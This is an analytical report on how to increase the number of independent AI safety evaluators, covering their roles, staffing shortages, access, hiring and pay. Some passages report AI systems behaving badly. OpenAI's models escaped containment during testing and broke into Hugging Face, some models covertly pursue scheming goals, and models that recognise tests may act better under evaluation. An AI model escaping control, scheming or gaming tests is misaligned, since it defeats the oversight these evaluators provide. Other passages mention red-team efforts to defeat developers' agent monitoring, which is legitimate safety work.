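# Increasing the number of capable independent AI safety evaluators

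## What independent evaluators do and how few there are

An AI safety evaluation is a planned test of what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards prevent it from doing. Developers evaluate their own models. An independent evaluator is a person or organisation outside the developer that chooses its methods, interprets the results and reports them without undue influence from the developer. Most independent evaluators are small nonprofits, and the field is young. Beth Barnes founded one of the best known, Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), in 2022. She had spent three years at OpenAI and left partly because she thought a neutral third party should develop such tests, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*.

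Developers use evaluation results to decide when and how to release a model. If a model is very capable at hacking or biology, its developer can make it refuse certain requests from the general public. If it lies or does things nobody asked it to do, the developer can disclose the behaviour or postpone the release, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains.

Early tests mostly involved asking a chatbot questions. Many current tests are of agents, which are AI models that use tools and take many steps to complete a task. Testing an agent requires a harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions, memory and a budget. The same model can score differently in two harnesses, so part of the evaluator's job is to find out how much of a score is due to the model. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that results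 gain more sources of variance each time the scope widens, from a model to a system to several agents together.

### Testing a model and auditing a company

People use "evaluation" for two different jobs. A tester gives a model tasks and measures what happens, which requires access to the model and computing power. An auditor needs documents and answers from the company's staff to judge whether the company followed its own safety rules, whether its internal tests measured the right thing, and whether the evidence supports the decision to release the model. A company can pass an audit of its procedures and still release a model with a dangerous ability that those procedures weren't designed to find.

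Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from an industry body whose members are AI developers, sorts outside work by its purpose:

- Confirmation checks the developer's own work, by re-running its tests, reviewing its methods or tracing the argument from results to safety claims.
- Robustness work applies the outsider's own methods to the same safety question, and includes deliberate attempts to break the safeguards.
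- Supplementation lends the developer expertise or extra hands during a busy period.

Robustness work best fits the definition of independent evaluation because the outsider chooses the method. Supplementation can be useful without meeting that definition, since a specialist who builds a test to the developer's specifications may have no say in how the result is interpreted or published.

METR does both testing and auditing, and its published assessments have shifted toward auditing. Nine of the eleven it lists for 2025 are evaluations of particular models, compared with two of the seven from January to September 2026. The other five from 2026 are two reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, an attempt to defeat Anthropic's internal monitoring of its agents, a general risk report, and an investigation of a hacking incident. These numbers are small, but the shift matters for anyone training evaluators,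 because reviewing a company's argument takes different skills from building a test.

### One evaluation, from invitation to report

A pre-deployment evaluation, a test of a model before its public release, normally starts with an invitation, since only the developer has the model. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice. The testing period can be even shorter. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, agreed on five business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release, but it received four and cut the scope of its assessment. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

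The project lead decides what to cut. The lead also agrees the dates, scope and terms of publication with the developer, then keeps everyone else to them. In August 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute advertised for a technical programme manager to do this kind of work in its team for cyber and autonomous systems. The institute described running research programmes both rigorously and fast as a discipline of its own.

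A threat specialist then works out what to look for. In biology, the specialist needs to identify which step stops would-be attackers today and whether the model removes that obstacle. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of checking that questions about laboratory protocols represent the bottleneck in making a biological weapon. The expertise needed depends on the risk. Cyber risks call for a security expert, and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that builds tools for AI evaluation and oversight, has advertised for researchers who know mental health or child safety and have enough technical skill to develop evaluation methods.

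The task writer turns the specialist's concern into tasks with scoring rules. A test of facts about pathogens may measure general knowledge of microbiology rather than the ability that concerns the specialist, and a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the player breaks into a practice computer to find a hidden string, may measure skill at puzzles. Tasks can also be so easy that passing them gives no warning of danger, or so hard that a model fails them even though it is already dangerous. The writer may also arrange a human baseline, which is the measured performance or time of skilled people on the same tasks, because a score is hard to interpret without one.

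The engineer builds the harness and handles elicitation, which means trying to get the model's best performance so that a low score reflects the model's limits rather than the tester's mistakes. A broken tool or a badly worded instruction can produce the same failure as a real lack of ability, so the engineer has to read failed attempts and work out the cause. Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests whether AI systems covertly pursue their own goals, described the job in a recruitment notice as running a campaign every couple of weeks on models from the major developers. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, complicates the work because the model may then behave better than it would in use.

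The statistician then works out how uncertain the score is. Suppose a model solves 20 of 50 tasks, a score of 40%. If the tasks are a fair and independent sample of the ability being tested, the standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 50), or about 7 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 26% to 54%. If the developer has set its alarm level at 50%, this test cannot show whether the model is above or below that level. Repeating each task many times removes the noise from the model's randomness, but not the uncertainty from having only 50 tasks. The task writer would need about 200 tasks to halve the interval. Four days of access is not enough time to write the other 150, so evaluators have to build most of their material before they are invited.

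Finally, an editor produces the report and checks that its claims don't go beyond the evidence. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on the risk of humans losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results apply much beyond the specific settings of the test. A good report therefore describes those settings. Developers usually summarise outside results in a "system card", the document they publish with a new model, often with little detail about the method. Some evaluators also publish full reports on their own websites, and those who follow AEF-1 disclose their working conditions and conflicts of interest. The short testing period for Astra became public through such a disclosure.

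Few organisations have a separate person for each of these roles. In a group of 20 or 30 people, one researcher will probably write tasks, build the harness and analyse the results, and losing that person can stop a project.

### Kinds of evaluator and what threatens their independence

Nonprofits such as METR and Transluce can fund their work with donations. METR takes no money from AI companies, refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, and receives a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office, the EU body that oversees the largest models. It does accept free use of the companies' models, and it needs a lot of it. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that this free use, together with its work on unreleased models, gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies. An evaluator that refuses payment still depends on access, which a developer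 can withdraw without giving a reason.

For-profit evaluators earn revenue from customers, which lets them grow without donors. Vals AI sells measurements of how well models perform on professional tasks. RegTech Analyst's *Gray Swan raises $40m to make AI deployment secure* reports that 11 recent system cards list Gray Swan, a security company that grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University, as a security evaluator. Apollo Research joined this group in January 2026, when it became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter. Apollo Research (2026) cited fast-growing market demand for its research and evaluations, and set up new governance mechanisms to hold the company to its mission. Relying on customers can also create a conflict of interest, because an auditor who publishes an unfavourable report may lose business, as Suresh Venkatasubramanian,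 a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026). Large consultancies can have a further conflict. Accenture is supplying Anthropic with embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer, while another part of the firm has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote its products.

Government institutes do not need a developer's money and can have access to classified knowledge about weapons. They can be highly independent of developers but still closely tied to government policy. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, evaluates models and is also tasked with guarding against foreign regulation of American technology that it considers burdensome. Developers may reasonably wonder whether it holds American and foreign models to the same standards. Government institutes can also have personal ties to developers. Several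 leaders of the UK's AI Security Institute previously held senior posts at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. This does not prove bias, and a new institute would probably have struggled to find people with the necessary experience elsewhere.

University researchers have salaries that do not depend on any one test, and a professional interest in publishing unwelcome findings. They can lose this independence if a developer funds their research or approves their papers. Individuals can test any public model from an ordinary account and publish what they like, but they see a model before its release only if invited, and some hope to work for the company whose model they are testing.

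Evaluators do not need a developer's invitation to test a model that anyone can download. METR lists 22 assessments and marks three as having had no company involvement, all of them of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. CAISI has likewise assessed GLM-5.2, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Every entry on METR's list for OpenAI's and Anthropic's closed models is a partnership.

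### Why demand rose

In October 2026, CNBC wrote that independent evaluators had occupied a relatively sleepy corner of the industry just two months earlier. A run of incidents changed that. In July, OpenAI's models escaped containment during testing and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and OpenAI brought in two METR employees and a contractor to help write the public account. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place outside evaluators inside his company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea.

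The voluntary White House Accord followed on 29 September 2026. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the one-page document. It commits their companies to monitor their systems' capabilities and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator on their safety practices. President Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Because the accord accepts either an auditor or an evaluator, a company could keep its promise by having an auditor review its paperwork, without any outside test of a model. CNBC noted that funding, the level of access and the lines of reporting are still undecided.

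The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories whose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk commit to having qualified independent external evaluators test those models, in addition to their own testing. The Code allows exceptions when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, and when the developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. NPR accordingly describes outside evaluation in the EU as recommended, not required. A shortage of qualified evaluators weakens the commitment further, because developers can more often truthfully say that they found none.

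Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028. This creates steady work for people who can examine a company's safety practices, whereas pre-deployment testing comes in bursts before each release. California has also passed laws on independent verification, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress, would introduce licensed verification organisations at the federal level.

### How many people do the work

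The Frontier Model Forum said in 2025 that few organisations could carry out rigorous and secure assessments, and the staff counts for 2026 support this. METR, Apollo Research and the UK institute publish their own staff counts or lists. The best available figure for Transluce comes from a recruiter's advertisement, EQL Tech's *People Operations Manager* (2026). The figure for Vals AI comes from a CNBC interview with its chief executive, Rayan Krishnan.

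| Organisation | Staff | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | 25 technical and 7 operations, plus leadership and policy staff | November 2026 | METR |
| Apollo Research | 37, of whom 27 technical | July 2026 | Apollo Research |
| Transluce | 20, with a plan for more than 40 within a year | September 2026 | EQL Tech |
| Vals AI | roughly 30, up from 8 earlier in the year | October 2026 | CNBC |
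| UK AI Security Institute | more than 100 technical staff | June 2026 | AI Security Institute |

CNBC put METR's full-time staff below 50, based on METR's website, which is consistent with the names on the list. Together, the four private organisations employ between 120 and 140 people, including payroll and hiring staff. CAISI gives no headcount on its NIST page. It appears to be short of money. The White House's science director told Congress that it would benefit from more resources, and Representative Jay Obernolte put its likely need at close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

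Even these totals overstate how many people are available to test a new model for dangerous abilities. Vals AI mostly measures performance on industry tasks. Apollo Research has a product team, and its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) reports that the organization's research has shifted from evaluating models for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals their developers did not intend, to studying how scheming arises.

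AI developers are far larger than the evaluators. In March 2026, Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reported that the business intelligence firm Glass.ai had searched public profiles and found 373 people working full time on safety among the more than 11,000 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called the estimate too low but gave no figures of their own. Even by this estimate, the four developers have nearly three times as many safety staff as the four evaluators have staff in total.

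Independent evaluators are growing at different rates. Vals AI almost quadrupled its staff in under a year and announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026. METR had 20 employees when TIME profiled it in March 2024, and still had fewer than 50 two and a half years later. Over six months of 2026, METR secured about $71 million in funding commitments, more than five times the contributions it received in all of 2024.

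## Finding out which shortage limits the work

A group's binding constraint is the resource whose shortage currently limits its output, so adding more of any other resource does not help. For an evaluation group, it could be trainees, experienced researchers, access to models or money. Prominent people in the field disagree about which of these is scarcest. The answer determines whether a funder should pay for a training programme, a senior hire or someone to negotiate with developers.

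### Calculating the constraint

A group can find which shortage limits its work by listing the resources that one finished evaluation uses and working out how many evaluations its supply of each would allow. If the group has an amount S of a resource and each evaluation needs an amount r, that resource allows S/r evaluations. The resource with the smallest S/r is the limit, and the group can complete only that many evaluations, rounded down to a whole number.

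For example, a hypothetical group is planning its year. Each evaluation needs 30 weeks of junior staff time, 4 weeks of senior staff time, one access slot (a period in which a developer lets the group test a model) and $60,000 for computing, contractors and other non-salary costs.

| Resource | Supply for the year | Need per evaluation | Evaluations it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior time | 450 weeks | 30 weeks | 15 |
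| Senior time | 20 weeks | 4 weeks | 5 |
| Access | 6 slots | 1 slot | 6 |
| Money | $600,000 | $60,000 | 10 |

The group completes five evaluations before it runs out of senior time. It ends the year with 300 unused junior weeks, $300,000 in the bank and one expired access slot. A training programme that supplied another 100 junior weeks would only raise the unused total to 400.

Doubling senior time to 40 weeks would provide enough for ten evaluations, but the group could complete only six because it has only six access slots. The sixth evaluation would use 4 of the 20 extra senior weeks, leaving 16 unused. To do more, the group needs more slots or work that doesn't require one, such as testing models that anyone can download. If those tests take the same time and money, the 16 spare senior weeks and the remaining $240,000 are enough for four of them, for a total of ten.

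The group can also reduce the senior time each evaluation needs. Suppose a reusable harness, or a junior researcher who can check the routine results, saves one senior week per evaluation. The original 20 senior weeks are then enough for six evaluations, which is the same gain as doubling senior time, but without hiring anyone.

### Getting the numbers right

The figures for what each evaluation needs should come from records of the group's recent evaluations. Senior time is easy to underestimate because it includes interviewing candidates, negotiating with developers and checking drafts, as well as research. In the example, a small error would change the diagnosis. If an evaluation actually takes 5 senior weeks, the group can complete only four evaluations. If it takes 3, access already limits the work, and a new senior hire would not let the group complete more.

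Yearly totals can also hide a shortage that lasts a few weeks. Suppose three of the six slots open in the same month and the group has one senior researcher. That person has about four weeks that month, enough for one evaluation, so two slots expire even if the group has plenty of senior time later in the year. A group whose work depends on release dates should repeat the calculation for each busy period. It should also count each kind of specialist separately, since a spare week from a security expert won't help a biology evaluation that has no biologist.

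Different kinds of work need different rows in the table. A review of a company's safety argument may need a lot of senior time and little junior time. A test of a public model needs no access slot. Publishing an evaluation that uses confidential information requires the developer's permission, so a group that counts only published evaluations as finished should list that permission as a separate resource.

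### METR's shortage of researchers

Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, told Business Insider in 2026 that METR's problem was talent rather than money, as it had raised substantial funding but was struggling to hire enough researchers. Business Standard reports that METR had around 35 employees at the time and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000, and that it has since secured commitments of about $71 million.

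METR's finances support her view. If all 35 employees earned the top advertised salary, their pay would total about $17.6 million a year, so $71 million would cover four years. METR also has to pay for benefits, contractors and computing, but a shortage of cash is unlikely to have kept it at 35 people.

METR has also raised its pay. In 2024, it advertised $158,000 to $365,000 for a research scientist. METR's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), an advertisement for a research post, offered about $286,000 to $503,000. The bottom of the range rose by 81% and the top by 38%, although the two posts may not require the same experience. The 2026 post was on site in Berkeley, California, and was advertised to applicants in the United States. Some of the shortage may therefore come from METR's terms, and an evaluation organization that is based in London or hires remotely could find it easier to recruit.

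METR's reports to its donors make it less clear which shortage limits the work. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February says that the organisation was investing heavily in hiring. The next *Progress Report* (2026), for March to June, describes "strong interest from candidates". In those months METR hired researchers from top PhD programmes, moved some of its best infrastructure contractors into full-time jobs, and recruited operations and policy staff, including an experienced chief operating officer. It credited donors as well as candidates for these hires.

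So METR could find good people in the same year that Barnes complained of a shortage. Both can be true if METR wanted to grow faster than it did, or if many people applied and few met its standard. The hires also added less research capacity than it might appear, because the contractors already worked for METR and new PhD graduates usually need guidance before they can lead an evaluation. METR wrote the report for its funders, and the report gives no figures for applications, rejections or declined offers. Those figures would show whether METR lacks candidates, lacks good enough candidates, or loses good candidates to better offers.

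How much a training programme can help depends on which shortage applies. If METR rejects most applicants because they cannot yet lead a project, training more beginners will not help it this year, though some of them may be able to lead one in a few years. If strong candidates choose AI companies instead, training more of them may help less than improving the job offers they turn down.

Money and talent are also hard to separate when an evaluator competes with AI companies for staff. In a fundraising note for METR, Elizabeth Barnes wrote that the central constraint on METR's work was hiring excellent researchers and engineers. She added that fundraising limited hiring to some degree, because AI companies' pay was rising so quickly. METR now describes its base salaries as competitive with those of the top AI companies, but base salary excludes shares, which a nonprofit cannot offer and which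 can be worth a great deal at a fast-growing company. More money might therefore help METR hire more people, but at a rising cost per hire.

### Access in 2024 and 2026

In 2024, two years before that interview, Barnes had instead thought that companies' willingness to share access and information was a bigger bottleneck than METR's capacity or expertise. She wrote that METR was "somewhat capacity constrained" and could not promise to evaluate every leading company's models thoroughly at short notice. But she rejected the idea that Anthropic would love to try more outside evaluation if only somebody could do it.

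METR's situation at the time explains her view. In May 2024, AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* reported that METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in the first half of 2023 and seemed to have had no special access since. METR said in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that nobody should regard those tests as audits. It had lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation, and confidentiality agreements did not allow it to disclose its findings outside the companies. Under those conditions, ten more researchers would have had few unreleased models to test.

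Barnes said that the companies' reluctance mattered most for work that takes little of METR's time, such as commenting on a company's draft safety policy or test plan, going through a checklist of good practice, or placing one METR employee inside a company to observe. A full evaluation takes much more labour, so METR's own capacity would have limited it sooner.

By 2026 METR was doing several of the things she had described. For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May, it had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies use them. One staff member spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to defeat its monitoring of AI agents. METR's *Updates* lists four pieces of company-specific work in the seven weeks to 5 November: a pre-deployment evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, two reviews of sections of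 Anthropic's August risk report, and a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring by one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research.

This increase in output is what one would expect if access had been the binding constraint in 2024 and developers then gave more of it. But METR's staff and funding also grew over the same period, so the increase doesn't prove that access was the constraint.

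Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, still saw access as the root problem in July 2026. He told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that developers give access voluntarily, so evaluators have to "stay on their good side". He considers short testing windows, limited use of the models and expensive benchmarks all "downstream" of this. His view implies that if developers had to give access, evaluators could insist on better terms, and much of the apparent shortage of time and money would disappear.

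This is convincing for testing windows and usage limits, which a developer can easily change. It explains less about the price of building tests. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, one in which models must find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, he said, he would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, competing with the Russian and North Korean governments. A benchmark with 20 flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran it, and better access to models would not reduce that cost.

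### What happens when developers open up

In October 2026 Anthropic gave METR employee-level access for six researchers. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expected the team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents while also designing its own tests. Krell was commenting from outside and offered no measurements, but his reasoning is plausible. Each new set of documents and systems takes time to read and understand, so an evaluation with better access can make good use of more researcher weeks.

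OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that analyses the internal workings of models. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo's part needs a team of six for four months. Apollo had 27 technical staff in July, so a team drawn entirely from them would take more than a fifth of them, and three such projects at once would take two thirds.

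thezvi argues that even these agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman had promised in September. Evaluators also may not be allowed to publish everything they see. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, after METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, Anthropic redacted some of the findings that had most informed METR's conclusions, including an analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers therefore could not check all of METR's reasoning, even though METR had the people, money and information for the work.

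### Who is short of money

"To a degree, the problem, as always, is money," Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University told CNBC in October 2026. He asked who would pay evaluators, and said that the field needs an ecosystem and a viable business model. His concern was lasting income for the whole field. METR's success with donors does not resolve that, because a few large gifts can fund one nonprofit without creating a way to fund others.

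METR's income from contributions can also be uneven. *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (METR, 2024) announced in October 2024 that METR's share of a $38 million award from the Audacious Project, a group of donors that funds large charitable projects, was about $17 million. Yet METR's contributions in 2024 totaled $13.6 million, so at least part of the award must have counted towards another year. The $71 million in commitments from 2026 may likewise be spread over several years, so comparing it directly with a single year's contributions could exaggerate the growth in METR's annual income.

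Money is more likely to limit a new organisation than METR. A new evaluator has to pay staff while it builds its tests and a reputation, and it has no published work to show to donors or customers. Whether money is the limit also depends on the kind of test. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that AI companies give METR free computing credits. These remove one large cost, but they do not pay for unpublished software flaws, or for skilled people to attempt tasks that take days.

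### Whether the diagnoses conflict

Identifying the date and organisation each claim refers to resolves most of the dispute. Barnes described METR in 2024, when it had little access, and in 2026, when it had a lot. Venkatasubramanian described a field with no settled source of income. A funder could accept all of these statements and still believe that METR needs experienced researchers, a start-up needs a grant and a university group needs an invitation from a developer.

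Barnes and Chan disagree about 2026, or at least their claims have different practical consequences. If Barnes is right, ten more experienced researchers at METR would produce more evaluations within a year with the access it already has. If Chan is right, the new researchers would face the same short access windows and usage limits, and some would have to wait. A record of how often METR turned down access for lack of staff, and how often its staff waited for access, would help settle this.

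For METR, the evidence from the second half of 2026 favours Barnes. METR was working with both OpenAI and Anthropic and had enough funding to pay a larger staff. Chan's diagnosis fits evaluators outside the small group that developers invite. OpenAI chose four organisations for its first embedded assessments, and an unknown group, even with excellent staff, would have had no access to OpenAI's unreleased models. Chan's point about dependence also applies to METR, since the companies could end their arrangements with it and lack of access would quickly limit its work again.

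### Signs of each shortage

A group that keeps poor records can still learn a lot from where work piles up and which resources go unused. These signs are often easiest to see among fellows, the trainees on fixed-term research placements whom many groups rely on for junior work.

| Scarce resource | Signs of a shortage | Signs that something else is scarcer |
|---|---|---|
| Senior time | Drafts wait weeks for review, fellows sit idle because nobody can direct them, and the group turns down access for lack of a project lead | Senior researchers have time for new projects but no model to test |
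| Junior time | Senior researchers write routine code and score results themselves, and approved projects have nobody to start them | Fellows ask for more work |
| Access | Finished tests wait for a model, and developers leave requests unanswered | Access windows expire before the group has used them |
| Money | The group skips human baselines, runs fewer repetitions than it planned, or cannot make offers to people it wants | Funds remain unused at the end of the year |
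| Permission to publish | Finished reports wait for the developer's approval, or lose important evidence to redaction | Reports wait for the group's own editor |

Some of these signs can mislead. Donors may have restricted unused funds to a particular purpose, so a group with money in the bank may still be unable to pay salaries. An access window may expire because the group had no staff ready, or because the developer offered too few days for anyone to finish. A vacancy may stay open because too few qualified people exist, the pay is too low, the location puts people off, or senior staff are too busy to interview.

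A small trial can help when the signs disagree. A group that suspects a shortage of senior time could borrow an experienced researcher for a month and count how many waiting drafts become finished reports. If the drafts get finished and fellows start new work, a permanent senior hire is probably worth the money. If the drafts then wait for a developer's approval, the group should work next on the terms of its agreement with that developer.

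## Recruiting and selecting evaluators

Few applicants for evaluator jobs have evaluated AI systems professionally, so most recruits bring a skill from another job and learn the rest. Recent job advertisements from METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute show which skills these employers require and which they are willing to teach.

### Where recruits come from

Machine-learning researchers know how to run experiments on models and how training can produce unexpected behaviour. Apollo Research's *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer* (2025) required experience of experiments related to scheming or evaluations, a record of good scientific writing and wide experience with language models, but not a degree or a previous job in the industry. METR (2026) was mainly hiring for the team that runs its evaluations, and wanted skill in software and in carrying out research more than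 in research science. Researchers who are used to spending a year on a paper have to learn to deliver results within a developer's release schedule. A new researcher can start by designing one test or analysing one set of results under an experienced lead.

Software engineers probably have the least to learn before they are useful. Apollo Research's *Evals Software Engineer* listed experience with evaluations, and even an interest in AI safety, as a bonus. METR required its infrastructure engineer to have eight years' professional experience with cloud systems, but familiarity with AI safety was optional. Engineers can start by maintaining the harness and the computers that run it. They must learn to treat failed attempts as data. Engineers are used to fixing an error and running the program again, but rerunning only the failures inflates the score. If a model succeeds on 40% of attempts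 and the engineer gives each failure a second try, the apparent success rate rises to 64%.

Security engineers can write hacking tasks or investigate incidents. METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics* (2026) advertised a post connected with METR's work inside AI developers. A security engineer will know how to read server logs, but may have to learn to interpret a model's written reasoning.

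Biologists and other domain specialists can tell whether an answer would work in a laboratory or only sounds plausible. The AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist (Virologist), Chem-Bio* (2026) required a doctorate in a relevant field or equivalent experience, and experience assessing biosecurity risks. The virologist did not have to be a machine-learning researcher, and coding was an advantage but not a requirement. Specialists can begin by writing tasks and scoring guides, but they must learn to write guides that different markers would apply in the same way. They can also review developers' safety arguments. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026) reports that SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

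Social scientists can design studies of how people use AI, and statisticians can work out how many tasks and repetitions a test needs. Both have to learn how models differ from human subjects, since a hundred attempts by one model are not equivalent to one attempt by each of a hundred people. Social scientists may also have to learn to program. The AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer* (2026), a post in its societal impacts team, required the ability to write well-built Python code and enough knowledge of machine learning to understand recent papers, while social science expertise was desirable but not required. A psychologist who cannot code would not have qualified, but could still start by designing a study or arranging a human baseline with an engineer's help.

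Professional auditors know how to trace a claim back to its evidence, sample records and question staff, so their natural first job is to check whether a developer followed its own safety policy. They need to learn enough about testing to notice, for example, when poor elicitation has made a low score meaningless. None of the advertisements above lists auditing experience, though Illinois's annual audits should create demand for it from 2028. Anthropic's planned work with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, is weak evidence of demand for auditors, because Reuters reports that it includes model evaluations and adversarial testing, which are technical jobs.

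Mid-career professionals from any of these fields also bring experience of running projects and managing people. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published material on hiring, Weronika Zurek found that research managers were particularly scarce, and noted that a good one need not be a great researcher. Someone who has managed projects elsewhere could start by handling an evaluation's timetable and its dealings with the developer, while learning to judge when a result is too weak to publish.

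### Required and teachable skills

These employers mostly require skills that take years to acquire, such as engineering, virology or experimental design, and will teach their own tools. Apollo and METR both use Inspect, an open-source framework for building evaluations, but Apollo treats experience with it as a bonus. Good writing takes longer to teach, and Apollo and the institute ask even technical staff to explain results clearly.

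Employers may be flexible about some requirements, as METR and Apollo encourage people to apply even if they do not meet every one. Apollo's requirements also differ between advertisements. Apollo Research's *Research Scientist/Engineer* (2026) did not list previous research on scheming among its key requirements for an evaluations post, while Apollo Research's *Careers at Apollo* still asks for direct experience of scheming or related subjects for research roles. Applicants without that experience should check the advertisement for the particular post.

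Residence rules are much less flexible. According to the AI Security Institute's *Careers*, the institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas. But its virologist needed the highest level of vetting, which typically requires about ten years' residence in the UK. As a nonprofit, METR can probably sponsor US H-1B visas outside the annual cap.

### Pay

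Evaluators' pay varies widely, even within London. The lowest figures in the table are for a post at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI (*AI Security Research Engineer*, 2026).

| Employer | Post | Location | Advertised salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Researcher or engineer | Berkeley | $285,548–$503,116 |
| METR | Infrastructure engineer | Berkeley | $285,548–$428,581 |
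| Apollo Research | Evaluations researcher or engineer | London | £100,000–£200,000 |
| AI Security Institute | Societal impacts engineer | London | £65,000–£145,000 |
| Alan Turing Institute | AI security research engineer | London | £45,505–£51,241 |

Apollo put the top of its range at about $270,000, below the bottom of METR's. In September 2026, Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* listed a newer Apollo research post at £136,000 to £258,000 in London and $204,000 to $385,000 in San Francisco. The London minimum is higher than all but the top pay level at the AI Security Institute. The institute also pays 28.97% of base salary into a pension, but base salary is about half of total pay at the higher levels, so the contribution for someone earning £145,000 in total is about £21,600 a year.

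METR's advertised pay for researchers also rose during 2026. In March, METR offered $250,000 to $450,000 for the post of *Member of Technical Staff, Research*. By June, its combined advertisement for research posts listed a range that was more than 10% higher at both ends.

METR claims in *Careers* that its base salaries are competitive with those of top AI labs, but gives no figures there. Even if they are, a developer that also offers shares can pay much more in total. If METR and a developer both paid salaries of $400,000, and the developer added shares worth $200,000 a year, METR's offer would be a third lower. Apollo, now a for-profit, can narrow this gap by offering its own shares, as it does in its 2026 advertisement for evaluations staff. These may be worth less than a large developer's, or nothing if Apollo fails.

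### What each selection method costs and reveals

METR evaluates candidates mainly through work tests. Its process can include a coding test, take-home work, interviews and an in-person trial of about two days. METR pays for work tests and trials where visa rules and other restrictions allow. An older METR notice described a trial of one to four weeks. A two-day trial is easier for a candidate who has a job, but it shows little about how the person handles problems that arise weeks into a project.

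Apollo's hiring process consists of a half-hour call, a take-home task of up to two and a half hours, usually three one-hour interviews, and a final hour with its leaders. Interviewing each candidate who reaches the end therefore usually takes four and a half hours, plus the time to mark the task. Apollo bases its technical interviews on the job and avoids general coding puzzles. For its virologist post, the AI Security Institute had one of its specialists discuss the take-home test with the candidate. Such a discussion is a good way to check whether candidates understand work that an AI model may have helped them produce.

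The illustrative costs below assume that staff time costs $200 an hour and that candidates earn $100 an hour for paid tasks, trials and contracts.

| Method | Staff time | Cost per candidate | What it reveals | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application | 5 minutes | $17 | Past work and reasons for applying | Whether the applicant did the work described |
| Timed coding test with automatic scoring | 5 minutes | $17 | Basic programming ability | Judgement about evidence |
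| Paid three-hour task | 1 hour | $500 | Quality of work on a realistic problem | Teamwork |
| Bounty | 2 hours | $800 | Ability to finish work unsupervised | Teamwork, and who did the work |
| Two-day trial | 8 hours | $4,200 | Response to questions and criticism | Performance on long projects |
| Three-month contract | 52 hours | $62,400 | Reliability over time | Good people who cannot leave a secure job |

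The bounty figure assumes that the group pays $2,000 for one in five submissions and spends two hours reviewing every submission. The trial figure includes $1,000 for travel. If the contractor is good, most of the contract's cost pays for useful work, so the contract is less expensive than it looks.

A group can save money by using the cheap methods first. If it reads 300 applications, gives 60 people the coding test, pays 20 to do the three-hour task and invites four to a trial, it spends $32,800 and 82 staff hours. Giving the paid task to all 300 would cost $150,000 and take 300 hours. The shorter process still takes about two working weeks of staff time. If senior researchers do all of it, that is half the senior time one evaluation needed in the earlier example.

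Early filters also reject good people. Zurek notes that even the best assessment methods correlate only moderately with job performance, and that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Suppose test scores and later performance both follow bell curves, with a correlation of 0.5. A programme that takes the top 3% of scorers would admit only about one in five of the applicants who would have been in the top 3% of performers. Early filters should therefore remove only clearly unsuitable applicants. Zurek suggests that programmes could also invite applicants whom other programmes narrowly rejected straight to the second round.

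### METR's bounty and its contractors

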